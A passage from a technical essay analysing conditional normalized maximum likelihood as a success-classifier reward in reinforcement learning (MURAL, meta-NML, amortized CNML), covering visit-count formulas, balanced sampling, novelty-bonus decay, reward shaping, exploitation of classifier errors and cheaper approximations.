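|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

With b limited, the CNML reward now rises towards the goal. The plain classifier's reward rises more steeply under the same limit, so the guidance comes from the limit, and CNML weakens that guidance. CNML does give a higher reward at state 3, where the plain classifier's reward is close to zero. Whether CNML produces a useful slope with a neural network therefore depends on how the network generalizes, which the minimax argument does not cover.

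### Is the classifier Bayesian?

Li and colleagues call their success classifiers Bayesian and say that CNML imposes a uniform prior over outcomes. A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior distribution over models, updates it on the data, and averages their predictions using the updated weights. CNML takes the single best model for each label and normalizes the resulting probabilities, with no averaging and no prior in its definition.

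The two agree when each state has its own separate parameter, because Laplace's rule is exactly what a Bayesian would predict from a uniform prior on an unknown success rate. The description is accurate in that case but not in general. In the corridor, suppose a Bayesian believes that success begins at some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 8. The probability of success at x is then (x − 2)/6, which is 0.17 at 3, 0.5 at 5 and 0.83 at 7. CNML with the same threshold models gives 0.5 at all three. Averaging over the models provides guidance that CNML loses by picking the best model for each label, although the Bayesian's slope is only as good as the assumption about where the threshold might be.

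CNML has deeper connections to Bayesian prediction, mostly for large samples or special models. *Relations Between the Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood Distributions and the Latent Information* (2014) cites a result that two conditional versions of NML approach Bayesian prediction with the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior derived from the model class, though the paper argues that other priors suit the minimax problem better. A Bayesian who treats observations as independent given the model assigns a sequence the same probability in any order. According to *Extendable MDL* (2013), sequential NML has this property if and only if it is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior. Large-sample agreement matters little for a reward, because CNML is supposed to help in the states where the agent has little or no data.

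### Is it calibrated?

The regret argument doesn't justify the word "calibrated". Calibration compares scores with frequencies, and the minimax problem contains no frequencies, because D, s and the label are all fixed and an adversary may choose the label. If success in the corridor began at 7, a score of 0.5 throughout the gap would still be minimax optimal at every point, but it would overstate success there by a factor of three, since five sixths of the gap would be failures.

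Calibration therefore has to be tested experimentally. Zhou and Levine report that their approximation compares favourably with several earlier methods on inputs unlike the training data. This is useful evidence about classifiers trained on correct labels, but a success classifier doesn't have correct labels.

### One prediction and many steps

The minimax guarantee covers one prediction at one state, not the rewards an agent collects over thousands of steps. *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (2013) describes the sequential version as the strategy that would be optimal if the next step were the last round of the game.

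Even for a single prediction, the guarantee is weak in the gap, where the agent needs it most. CNML's regret there is exactly log 2, so its worst case is no better than that of a predictor that ignores all data and always answers 0.5, whose regret never exceeds log 2.

More data does not always improve CNML's predictions. Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, consider models in which exactly one input has label 1 and all others have label 0. Suppose a learner has seen any number of different inputs, all labelled 0. A model that gives a new input label 1 fits all the data, and so does a model that gives it label 0 and places the 1 on another unseen input. CNML therefore predicts one half, and its regret stays at log 2 however large the dataset becomes. They prove this for both the new-label and the whole-sequence versions. For an agent searching for a single hidden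 goal, a constant reward of 0.5 for each new place might be a good incentive to keep looking, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that the next place is the goal.

Their alternative leaves out each data point in turn, predicts its label from the rest, and averages the regret over all the points. With N points, the best achievable average is at most about d log(N)/N, where d is the model class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. This average shrinks towards zero as N grows for every class of finite VC dimension, including the one above. Other variants handle inputs that depend on earlier outcomes, as an agent's states do. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) lists two of them, sequential NML and a 2024 method called contextual NML, which has a minimax property similar to the original's.

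The regret bounds for CNML and its variants concern only the loss from predicting labels, and an agent can seriously exploit a classifier whose average loss is small. If a classifier scores one failure at 0.9 and is right about 999 other states, that error adds only 0.0023 to its average log-loss, but an agent trained on the score may find that one state and stay there. A guarantee for the reward would have to limit how much real success the agent loses by maximizing r, including in states it reaches because r is too high there. It would also have to hold while the classifier and the policy keep changing each other's data.

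## Mathematical results on visit counts, guidance and exploitation

The regret bounds don't show how much reward an agent would receive by following the CNML reward for thousands of steps. Simple counting gives the answer in the *tabular* setting, where the classifier has an independent parameter for each state. Li and colleagues derived an exact formula for the reward in this setting, and it is their main theoretical reason for saying that CNML encourages exploration.

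### The visit-count theorem

If a state occurs G times among the success examples and N times among the agent's visits, which are all labelled as failures, an ordinary maximum likelihood fit gives it a success probability of G/(N + G). Each of CNML's two refits adds one more example of the state.

- With an added failure, the probability of failure is p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1).
- With an added success, the probability of success is p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1).

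The two denominators are the same, so they cancel when we normalize:

r = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It is also a weighted average of two numbers:

r = (N + G)/(N + G + 2) × G/(N + G) + 2/(N + G + 2) × 1/2.

The first number, G/(N + G), is the fraction of successes in the data, and its weight approaches 1 as data accumulate. The second is one half, weighted as if it came from two extra observations, one success and one failure. A single number can therefore combine an estimate of success with a bonus for novelty.

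The bonus is the amount by which r exceeds the observed fraction. A little algebra gives

r − G/(N + G) = (N − G) / ((N + G)(N + G + 2)).

This is positive if the agent has visited the state more often than the state appears among the examples, and negative if it has visited less often. If G = 0, the observed fraction is zero, so the whole reward, 1/(N + 2), is bonus.

| Visits N | Reward with G = 0 | Reward with G = 10 |
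|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 11/12, about 0.92 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 0.10 |
| 988 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

When G = 0, the formula has no term for a state's distance from success, so the theorem supports the claim about exploration but not the claim about guidance.

### Success states lose their reward too

Worryingly, the rewards in the right-hand column fall towards zero even though the user supplied these states as successes, because the program labels the agent's successful visits as failures. After ten visits, the reward for a state with ten success examples is no higher than for a state the agent has never seen. After 988 visits, it is about 0.01.

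To see what this could do to behaviour, imagine an agent that can jump to any of 101 states at each step and always picks the one with the highest reward. One state has ten success examples and the other 100 have none. The agent begins at the success state, leaves when its reward drops below one half, and returns when the rewards elsewhere have dropped far enough. In the long run it keeps all the rewards roughly equal, which requires

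(G + 1)/(N + G + 2) = 1/(N′ + 2),

where N′ is the number of visits to each ordinary state. With G = 10, this gives N = 11N′ + 10. The agent visits the success state about 11 times as often as any other state, but there are 100 others, so it spends only about a tenth of its time succeeding.

### What balanced sampling repairs

Li and colleagues' practical algorithm avoids much of this erosion by balancing the two classes instead of using the raw counts. Each time it retrains the classifier, it draws a dataset of 2,048 points, half from the success examples and half from the stored visits. With 150 success examples, each appears about seven times among the 1,024 positives.

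Let g be the share of the success examples that fall in a given state, and f the share of the stored visits. Putting the expected counts into the theorem gives approximately

r = (1,024g + 1) / (1,024(g + f) + 2).

If all the success examples are in one state and the agent never leaves it, then g = f = 1 and the reward is exactly one half, which is the lowest it can fall however long the agent stays. A state without success examples can't give a reward above one half, so the 101-state agent would no longer get a higher reward by leaving.

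The repair works less well if the examples are varied. Suppose the 150 examples are 150 different states, and the agent learns to reach just one of them and stays there. Then g is 1/150 and f is 1, which gives a reward of about 0.008. To keep a reward of one half, the agent would have to spread its visits over all 150 states in the same proportions as the examples. In the door task, this could mean moving the arm around while the door stays at 45 degrees, which the task doesn't require.

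Balanced sampling also weakens the novelty signal. The replay buffer holds up to 500,000 steps, so a state visited 98 times makes up about 0.02% of a full buffer and appears in about one in five draws of 1,024 negatives. When it is missing, the classifier treats it as new. The state's reward averages about 0.47 over many draws, compared with 0.01 under the raw counts. The bonus therefore depends on a state's share of the buffer rather than its total visits, so it stops shrinking if the agent's behavior stabilizes.

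These figures come from applying the tabular formula to the sample sizes in the MURAL experiments, not from measurements. Positions in those tasks are continuous, so the agent hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice, and which visits count as similar depends on the network. But the figures show that the published theorem and the practical algorithm reward different things even without a neural network.

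### How fast should a novelty bonus fade?

Novelty bonuses often shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. The CNML bonus shrinks much faster, roughly as 1/n. After 100 visits, 1/√n is 0.1 and 1/n is 0.01.

*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) analyzes what an agent gains and loses with the faster rate. The agent knows the rewards but must estimate the transition probabilities from experience. It adds a bonus of β/(1 + n) for each action in each state and plans as if its estimates were correct. The count n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, plus any counts implied by its prior beliefs, and β scales the bonus.

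PAC-MDP, a standard guarantee in this field, requires that, with high probability, the agent performs nearly as well as the best possible policy on all but a limited number of steps. This number can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Kolter and Ng proved that no bonus bounded by β/nᵖ with p greater than 1/2 can have this guarantee, which rules out a 1/n bonus.

Kolter and Ng's proof uses a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, but the agent doesn't know this probability. The second always gives a reward slightly below 3/4, which the agent knows. After n tries, the average reward from the first action typically differs from 3/4 by about 0.43/√n, which is 0.043 at n = 100. A bonus of 0.1 is large enough to offset an error of that size, but a bonus of 0.01 isn't. With the smaller bonus, the agent switches to the second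 action after an unlucky run and collects no more data about the first, so it never finds out that its estimate was too low. They show that, for some environment of this kind, the agent remains suboptimal forever with a probability of more than 0.15.

The faster rate still has a guarantee of its own. An ideal Bayesian agent with a prior over possible environments would explore only as much as it expects to benefit within its planning horizon. With β = 2H², where H is the number of steps in the horizon, Kolter and Ng's agent comes close to this ideal on all but a polynomial number of steps. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the bonus can fade faster because the agent only has to match the ideal Bayesian agent. That ideal agent isn't PAC-MDP either and may never find the best policy.

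Slower decay wastes time in practice, because the agent keeps checking things it already knows well enough. Kolter and Ng compared the two rates on a chain of five states, averaging over 500 trials, and the 1/n agent earned more reward. Both agents did best with β around 2.5, whereas the theorem requires 72 at the horizon of 6 used in the experiment. Kolter and Ng warn that the problem is too small for a rigorous comparison.

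*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) gives a later result that is more favourable to 1/n. It studies an agent that first explores without any reward and must then be able to compute a good policy for whatever reward it receives. Bonuses that scale with 1/n improved the best known bound on the number of attempts needed by a factor of the horizon. The right rate therefore depends on what the exploration is for. An agent under CNML that has not yet found any success is in a situation similar to this reward-free phase.

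None of these theorems covers MURAL. The agents in the proofs build a model of the environment, so they can plan a route to a poorly explored place. MURAL's agent builds no such model and assigns rewards only to states it has recorded. It must reach a new state by chance before it can learn that the state's reward is high, although its neural network may generalize from nearby states. Designers of an ordinary bonus can also adjust β, but the CNML formula fixes the weight of novelty relative to success. Kolter and Ng's two-action example is best read as a warning about noise. If a correct pull on the door fails often enough, a bonus that fades quickly gives the agent little reason to keep trying it.

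### The shaping theorem and why it doesn't apply

A bonus of any size may keep the agent from doing the task. Shaping in the strict sense adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task's reward for each move, where Φ is called the *potential*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such shaping can't change which policy is best.

The reason it works is that the extra rewards cancel. Over a whole run, the discounted sum is

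(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra rewards must add up to zero whenever the agent returns to where it began. Otherwise, the agent may learn to repeat the loop instead of completing the task. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

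Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states it, potential differences are the only additive change that preserves the set of optimal policies for arbitrary transition dynamics. The paper extends this result to cases where some properties of the dynamics are known.

The CNML reward doesn't have this form, because the agent receives r(s) at every step it spends in s. Suppose the door at 30 degrees scores 0.6 and the classifier stays fixed. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the door there forever gives a discounted return of 60. If 0.6 were instead the potential of that state, each step of holding would give 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006, for a discounted total of −0.6. Swinging the door back and forth would not increase this total.

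Ordinary novelty bonuses have the same problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they aren't potential-based and that, without correction, they can make novelty more attractive than finishing the task. The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also says they may change the optimal policy, but cites extensive experiments in which they helped agents learn better policies. A reward may therefore still work without a guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy.

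The CNML reward might be convertible into a potential. Retraining the classifier isn't necessarily an obstacle, because researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts arbitrary extra rewards into a potential-based form for episodic tasks without changing the optimal policies.

These methods protect an existing task reward, but an agent given only success examples has none. Under the potential-based reward alone, every policy would earn −Φ(s₀) from a given starting state, so the agent would have no basis for preferring one policy to another. The CNML reward is the agent's only definition of the task, so it has to make some policies better than others.

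### Exploitation under the counting rule

If a frozen classifier mistakes a failure for a success, it will keep making that error throughout reinforcement learning, so its designers have to prevent such errors in advance. To do this, *PAKT*, which freezes its classifier during reinforcement learning, uses about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a part that is only partly inserted or a memory module touching the wrong slot. This can work well if people can anticipate the near misses.

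Under CNML with separate states, visits correct the error. A state with no success examples starts at one half and falls to 1/(N + 2). If the program updated the reward after every visit, 1,000 visits would earn

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,001, or about 6.5.

A frozen score of 0.5 would earn 500 over the same visits.

But this correction comes from the on-policy negatives, not from the two refits. In VICE, a tabular maximum likelihood classifier would give the state a score of G/(N + G). If G = 0, that score is zero after a single visit, while CNML would still give the state one third. By this measure, CNML corrects a false success more slowly than VICE, the method it is supposed to improve on.

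CNML's own contribution is to the scores of states the agent has not yet visited. The maximum likelihood estimate for an unseen state is 0/0, so the data don't determine the score, and training could leave it anywhere up to 1. CNML sets it to one half. More generally, r exceeds one half only if G is greater than N, so no state outside the examples can score above one half. A success state scores higher than all of them as long as it has fewer visits than examples. CNML avoids a few potentially large errors but introduces many moderate ones, because every unseen failure now starts at one half, including those that an ordinary classifier would have scored near zero.

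How much this matters depends on the number of states. Dividing each of the four numbers in the door task into 20 intervals gives 160,000 cells, and a full replay buffer would hold only about three visits per cell. Each misleading reward is short-lived, but an agent could spend all of its training moving from one to the next.

Balanced sampling stops real successes from losing their reward, but it also slows the correction of false ones. Li and colleagues collect 1,000 steps in each round of training. If the agent spends an entire round in one false success and the buffer is full, only about two of those visits appear among the 1,024 negatives, and the average reward falls only to 0.28. Lowering it to 0.1 takes more than 4,000 visits, whereas 8 are enough with raw counts.

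This trade-off is unavoidable with raw counts because the formula contains only N and G, so a mistaken success example loses its reward as fast as a genuine one. If the user accidentally includes a photograph of a closed door, the reward for that state is 2/(N + 3), which falls towards zero with repeated visits. The reward for every real success state with one example falls at the same rate.

### When states share parameters

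The results so far assume that each state has its own parameter. A neural network shares parameters across states, and Li and colleagues want this sharing because it provides the guidance. They argue that states from which success is easy to reach often have similar representations to the success states, so high scores at the success states spread to the states around them. They describe this similarity as a common feature of practical environments but don't prove it. They also test what happens without it, using a maze with shuffled coordinates, where nearby positions no longer have similar coordinates.

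The theory therefore supports exploration and guidance under incompatible assumptions, because the visit-count theorem holds only when states share no features, while guidance depends on substantial sharing. No published theorem covers the intermediate case in which MURAL operates.

Sharing also undermines the argument about exploitation. The cap of one half on unseen states disappears. In the corridor example from the previous section, with failures at 0, 1 and 2 and success examples at 8 and 9, the unvisited position 10 earned 0.78, more than either success example. Suppose the agent now visits position 10 ten times and the program labels every visit a failure. Refitting the same logistic regression, without balancing the classes, gives these rewards:

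| Position | Before the visits | After ten visits to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, success example | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 10, never a success example | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The false success at position 10 and the real one at position 8 have both lost most of their reward, but position 10 still gets slightly more. A logistic curve can't both rise and fall, so it can't be high at 8 and low at both ends. Once the agent has visited position 10 more than 15 times, the average failure lies to the right of the average success, and the maximum likelihood curve starts to slope downwards. The start of the corridor then scores higher than the success examples. Balancing the classes doesn't help, because both averages stay the same.

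This example exaggerates the danger, because a large neural network can make a much more local correction than a logistic curve can. But it does show that the tabular result, in which a visit lowers one score and leaves the others unchanged, doesn't always hold.

The exploitation can become permanent if the classifier can't distinguish a failure from a success. Suppose it treats a door at 40 degrees, which is a failure, the same as a door at 45 degrees, which is a success. If the agent always stops at 40, the classifier pools all 1,024 negatives with the 1,024 positives. The reward is then one half, the same as if the agent always stopped at 45, and more practice doesn't lower it. If the classifier distinguished the two angles, the reward at 40 degrees would fall to about 0.001.

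### When visiting is dangerous or impossible

A standard strategy is to assume that unfamiliar states are good until the data show otherwise, which Kolter and Ng call "optimism in the face of uncertainty". This strategy makes sense if mistakes only waste time. Ménard and colleagues make this condition explicit by studying agents that are free to make mistakes while they learn.

A physical robot, however, could be damaged by visiting an unfamiliar state, such as a collision that bends its wrist. The CNML reward for that state is one half before the first visit, as for any other new state, and falls only after the damage has occurred. The labels also don't distinguish a damaging collision from a harmless miss. Both earn one third after one visit, so the reward still encourages the agent to try the collision again. If states are treated separately, the agent also learns nothing about neighbouring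 positions that would cause the same damage. Avoiding this requires a separate penalty or a limit on the robot's movements, since the probability of success contains no information about harm.

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't gather more experience. If it imagines an outcome that the record doesn't contain, N is zero and stays zero. New evidence would never correct an optimistic score of one half, and the finished policy might depend on that score. Uncertainty about an outcome is therefore a reason to avoid it in this setting, and some offline methods use normalized maximum likelihood for that purpose.

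## Approximating the reward by meta-learning

To score one state with exact CNML, the program has to train the classifier to convergence twice. The agent needs a score for every state it reaches, so the cost adds up quickly. Li and colleagues timed the options in their mazes:

| | Plain classifier | Meta-NML | Two full refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one state | 0.0004 s | 0.0090 s | 15.19 s |
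| One training epoch | 23.5 s | 39 s | about 4 h 13 min |

In each epoch, the agent takes 1,000 steps and the program then retrains the classifier and the policy. The last figure is an extrapolation that adds the time for 1,000 full scorings to the plain classifier's epoch time. At that rate, filling the 500,000-step replay buffer would take 88 days, compared with about five and a half hours with meta-NML.

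Meta-NML replaces each refit with a single *gradient step*, one small change to the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Scoring a state still takes about 22 times as long as with a plain classifier, but a maze epoch takes only two thirds longer because scoring is a small part of an epoch. On the door task, an epoch takes 39 seconds, compared with about 20 for the plain classifier.

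### Training a network to refit in one step

A single gradient step normally changes a trained network very little. *Meta-learning* addresses this by training the network on many related problems so that it can learn a new one quickly. Li and colleagues use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. MAML finds starting parameters that do well after one more gradient step, rather than parameters that do well as they are, as ordinary training does.

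CNML's refits suit meta-learning because they are nearly identical. Each uses the same dataset plus one labelled point.

1. Draw a dataset D of 2,048 points, half from the success examples and half from the stored visits.
2. Pick n states and make two tasks from each, one that adds the state to D as a success and one that adds it as a failure. This gives 2n tasks. MURAL uses 128 per epoch, or 64 states.
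3. For each task τ, take a trial step from the starting parameters θ to θ′ = θ − α∇L(τ, θ), where L is the classification loss and α is the step size.
4. Measure the loss at θ′ and change θ to lower the average of these losses. The program differentiates through the trial step, so θ moves to wherever the step works best.
5. To score a state s, take one step from θ with s labelled a success and read off p₁. Then go back to θ, take one step with s labelled a failure, and read off p₀. The reward is p₁ / (p₁ + p₀), as before.

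Steps 3 and 4 together solve

minimize over θ: the average over τ of L(τ, θ − α∇L(τ, θ)).

The main text of the MURAL paper writes the optimization over α, which would mean tuning the step size and not the network's parameters. The appendix correctly uses θ. Both versions show a maximization, but L is a loss, so the optimization has to minimize it.

The starting network doesn't have to be a good classifier, since the agent never receives its unadapted score. The program repeats the meta-training every epoch, starting from the previous epoch's parameters, so it needs only a few updates each time.

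In the general description of meta-NML and the conference slides by Li and colleagues, step 2 makes a pair of tasks from every point in the dataset. The MURAL algorithm instead picks only from visited states, so the network is never trained on tasks that relabel a success example. This difference probably matters little, because the agent only needs rewards for states it has visited.

### What a single step can do

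The two adapted networks differ only because of the label on s. Every other point pulls the parameters the same way in both steps, so its effect cancels. If z(s) is the network's log-odds of success at s and D has N points, the usual loss for a two-class classifier gives

θ₁ − θ₀ = α∇z(s) / (N + 1).

With 2,048 points, this difference is tiny unless the network is very sensitive to its parameters at s. If the difference is tiny, p₁ and p₀ add to about 1 and the reward is the network's ordinary score, with no allowance for uncertainty. Meta-training has to create that sensitivity, which may be why the reward worked much worse when Li and colleagues left meta-training out.

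A made-up example shows how one gradient step can have a similar effect to counting visits. A state has its own parameter, its score starts at one half, and the step size is set so that each data point at that state shifts the log-odds by 1. After n visits labelled as failures, adding the state once more with a success label gives log-odds of 1 − n, and adding it with a failure label gives −1 − n. The table compares the resulting reward with the exact value, 1/(n + 2).

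| Visits n | One step | Exact CNML |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The approximation is good for two visits, but then the reward vanishes much too fast. Meta-training can improve on this by giving well-visited states a different starting score and sensitivity, so that θ already contains some information about visits before the query-time step.

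### Keeping the query point in every batch

Li and colleagues added two things to the basic method. The first deals with *minibatches*, the small samples of data usually used to compute each gradient step when training a neural network. MURAL's adaptation batches hold 64 points. A batch drawn at random from D and the query point would usually leave the query out, and training with either label would then produce the same network.

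The program therefore puts the query point in every batch and gives it a smaller weight to compensate. The weight follows from counting. A batch of size b has room for b − 1 other points, so one pass through N points takes

M = N / (b − 1), rounded up.

The query appears M times in that pass. To count as one data point overall, it needs a weight of 1/M each time, which is roughly (b − 1)/N. With N = 2,048 and b = 64, M is 33 and the weight is about 0.03.

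The paper inverts this ratio, printing it as (b − 1)/N rounded up. That equals 1 for any batch smaller than the dataset, so the query would keep its full weight and count 33 times. The paper's argument that the objective stays unchanged holds only with the ratio given here.

On average, the weighted version optimizes the same objective as the unweighted one, with less noise. In an example where the proposed label disagreed with the query's neighbours, Li and colleagues found that the unweighted version took longer to converge and that its loss spiked whenever a batch included the query. Zhou and Levine had used the same trick in their slow version of CNML.

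### The distance kernel

The other addition makes points near the query count for more. With only one step, gradients from thousands of unrelated points can drown out the label being tested. Li and colleagues multiply each point's loss by a *kernel*, a weight that shrinks with distance:

K = exp(−2.3 d / λ).

Here d is the Euclidean distance between the point and the query, and λ is the distance at which the weight falls to 0.1. The weight is applied both in meta-training and at query time, and λ was tuned separately for each task. In the mazes, which are 8 units across, λ is 0.5, so a point 1 unit away has a weight of 0.01.

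This changes the problem that the refits solve, because exact CNML gives all data points equal weight. Suppose the classifier simply fitted the best constant score around each query. If N_K is the sum of the weights of the failures and G_K is the sum for the success examples, the reward would be

r = (G_K + 1) / (N_K + G_K + 2).

This is the visit-count formula, except that a visit to a nearby state counts as a fraction of a visit. A real network won't follow it exactly, but it helps show what the kernel does. A state close to the success examples also gets part of their count, so the kernel itself may provide some of the guidance.

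For the door task, Li and colleagues chose λ = 0.25. The four state variables mix positions with an angle in radians, so if positions are in metres, moving the arm 25 centimetres reduces the weight as much as turning the door 14 degrees. Fourteen degrees is wide compared with the task's tolerance of about two degrees. With the arm in the same place, a door at 40 degrees has a weight of 0.45 relative to one at 45 degrees.

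If an agent always stops at 40 degrees and all the success examples are at 45, the formula above with balanced sampling would give 40 degrees a reward of 0.31, however long the agent stayed there. If the classifier treated the two angles separately, that reward would be 0.001. The reward at 45 degrees would still be higher, at 0.69, so the agent would have a reason to go there if it ever tried the last five degrees.

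### How well does one step match the ideal?

Li and colleagues checked the approximation on data from the S-shaped maze. They divided the maze into cells, computed the exact count-based reward for each, and compared this map with the meta-NML map after different numbers of gradient steps. They report that the one-step map matches the exact rewards fairly well in visited regions. Elsewhere, it slopes towards the goal. More steps bring the scores closer to the true inverse counts, and they say the match becomes arbitrarily close with enough steps.

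The comparison is visual, with no error figure. The paper also plots the average difference between the meta-NML scores and those of the maximum likelihood classifier. Most of the change occurs in the first step, which is the paper's justification for stopping there. However, the plot only shows that the scores have moved a long way from the maximum likelihood classifier's. It doesn't show whether they have ended up near CNML's.

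The cell-by-cell ideal is also a strange target for a reward that should guide the agent, because every unvisited cell scores one half and the reward has no slope there. If extra steps make meta-NML converge to this ideal, a more accurate approximation would lose the slope towards the goal. Li and colleagues say only that one step was enough for good performance in practice. One step may work because it stops short of the exact answer.

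### Most stored visits never reach the classifier

Balanced sampling, which weakens the novelty signal, is a second source of error and has nothing to do with gradient steps. The 1,024 or so negatives drawn per epoch cover nearly everything early on, but the coverage shrinks as the buffer fills:

| Epochs completed | Stored visits | Visits a state needs to be drawn once on average |
|---|---|---|
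| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 98 |
| 500 or more | 500,000 | 488 |

Even a state with 488 visits in a full buffer is missing from 37% of draws. If we treat states separately, its reward averages about 0.37, whereas counting every visit would give 0.002. The reward also fluctuates between epochs even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

The kernel partly fixes this, because a state can now count as visited if nearby states were sampled. Ignoring walls and edges, 1,024 negatives spread evenly over the 8-by-8 maze give 16 per unit of area. With λ = 0.5, their weights around any point add up to about 4.8, so the soft-count formula gives a reward of 0.15. An unvisited region far from the success examples would still get about 0.5. So in a two-dimensional maze, the sample is large enough to tell explored regions from unexplored ones. I expect this to work less well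 for the ant, because the same 1,024 points cover its 15-dimensional state space very thinly.

### Amortized CNML: replacing the data with a penalty

A year before MURAL, Zhou and Levine sped up CNML in a different way. Their method, amortized CNML, first summarizes the training data as an approximate *posterior* q(θ), a probability distribution over network parameters that is high for parameters that fit the data. They mostly use a Gaussian. The program then scores a new input x as follows.

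1. For each possible label y, start from the centre of q and search for the parameters that maximize log p_θ(y | x) + log q(θ).
2. Record the probability that those parameters give to y.
3. Normalize these probabilities over the labels.

The term log q(θ) penalizes parameters that fit the training data badly, so the program no longer needs the data itself. Five or ten gradient steps were usually enough for each label. A prediction took 0.08 seconds on a small network for handwritten digits, compared with 13.83 seconds for each epoch of fine-tuning in the slow version.

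Zhou and Levine also prove an error bound. If each approximate refit is within δ of the exact parameters, and the log-probabilities change by at most L per unit of parameter change, the final log-probabilities are off by at most 2Lδ. For smooth, convex losses, δ shrinks roughly as 1/n², where n is the number of training points. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the bound helps explain why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it does.

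The calibration tests used images that differed increasingly from the training set. One test rotated handwritten digits, and the other applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset. Both measured *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On strongly rotated or corrupted images, amortized CNML had clearly lower error than an ordinary network or a Bayesian average over the same posterior.

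Amortized CNML did not reliably help on familiar images. It was underconfident on unrotated digits. On uncorrupted CIFAR10 photographs, using a standard network, VGG16, its error was 0.012 with one approximate posterior, compared with 0.028 for the Bayesian average. With another posterior it did worse than the Bayesian average, with an error of 0.036 compared with 0.010.

Zhou and Levine compared amortized CNML with the slow version on digits. The amortized version was more cautious because the approximate posterior constrained the refits less than the actual data did. That extra caution made it better calibrated under strong rotation, so part of its advantage came from the approximation error.

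The slow version wasn't a very reliable reference, though. A neural network can fit the data equally well in several ways that give different predictions for the query, in which case CNML isn't uniquely defined. Zhou and Levine saw the probability of the proposed label rise and fall during fine-tuning, so the result depended on when they stopped.

Either method could in principle supply MURAL's reward, but Li and colleagues don't test amortized CNML in that role. They prefer meta-NML because it trains directly for fast refitting. Calibration on corrupted photographs doesn't show which works better for an agent, whose classifier gets a new dataset every epoch.

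### Are there better approximations now?

Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024), in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*, go further and remove the query-time optimization altogether. Their method, IF-COMP, uses an *influence function*, a formula from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if we added a data point. To a first approximation, refitting with label y changes the probability of that label from p to

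p × (1 + influence / n),

where n is the number of training points and the influence is large for inputs unlike the training data. They report that IF-COMP runs 7 to 15 times faster than amortized CNML and matches or beats strong alternatives at calibration, at finding mislabelled data and at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The formula multiplies the existing probability, which is a problem when rewards vanish. If a plain classifier gives an unvisited state a probability of one in a million, even a hundredfold increase raises it only to one in ten thousand. Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi address this kind of overconfidence by scaling down the network's log-odds before computing the influence. Dividing the log-odds by ten would turn one in a million into about 0.2. The scaling factor is another setting to tune, and in a reward it would directly control how much the agent explores.

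Influence functions are also a questionable substitute for real refits. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives three reasons they are unreliable for deep networks: the outcome of retraining depends heavily on the initial parameters, the usual numerical fix changes the problem being solved, and people rarely train networks to full convergence. They better approximate a restricted refit that penalizes moving away from the original network. This may be an advantage for CNML. Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi point out that a large unrestricted network can fit any label at a new input, so exact CNML would be uninformative there.

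Another shortcut is to keep most of the network fixed and apply CNML only to its last layer. The attraction is that simple linear models need no refits. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) shows that linear regression has an explicit solution. If X is the matrix of training inputs, with one input per row, adding the point (x, y) shrinks its own prediction error by a factor of 1 + h, where

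h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

and the regret works out to log(1 + h). The number h is small in directions that the training inputs cover well and large in directions they rarely cover. With a deep network, x would be the last layer's input, so the method can only notice differences that the earlier layers preserve. If those layers map a half-open door and an open one to the same features, h will be the same for both.

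*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores for detecting unfamiliar images, including several that use the last layer's inputs. The best-performing scores varied with the network and with how far the images were from the training set. A method that detects unfamiliar images well may therefore do badly on a robot's states.

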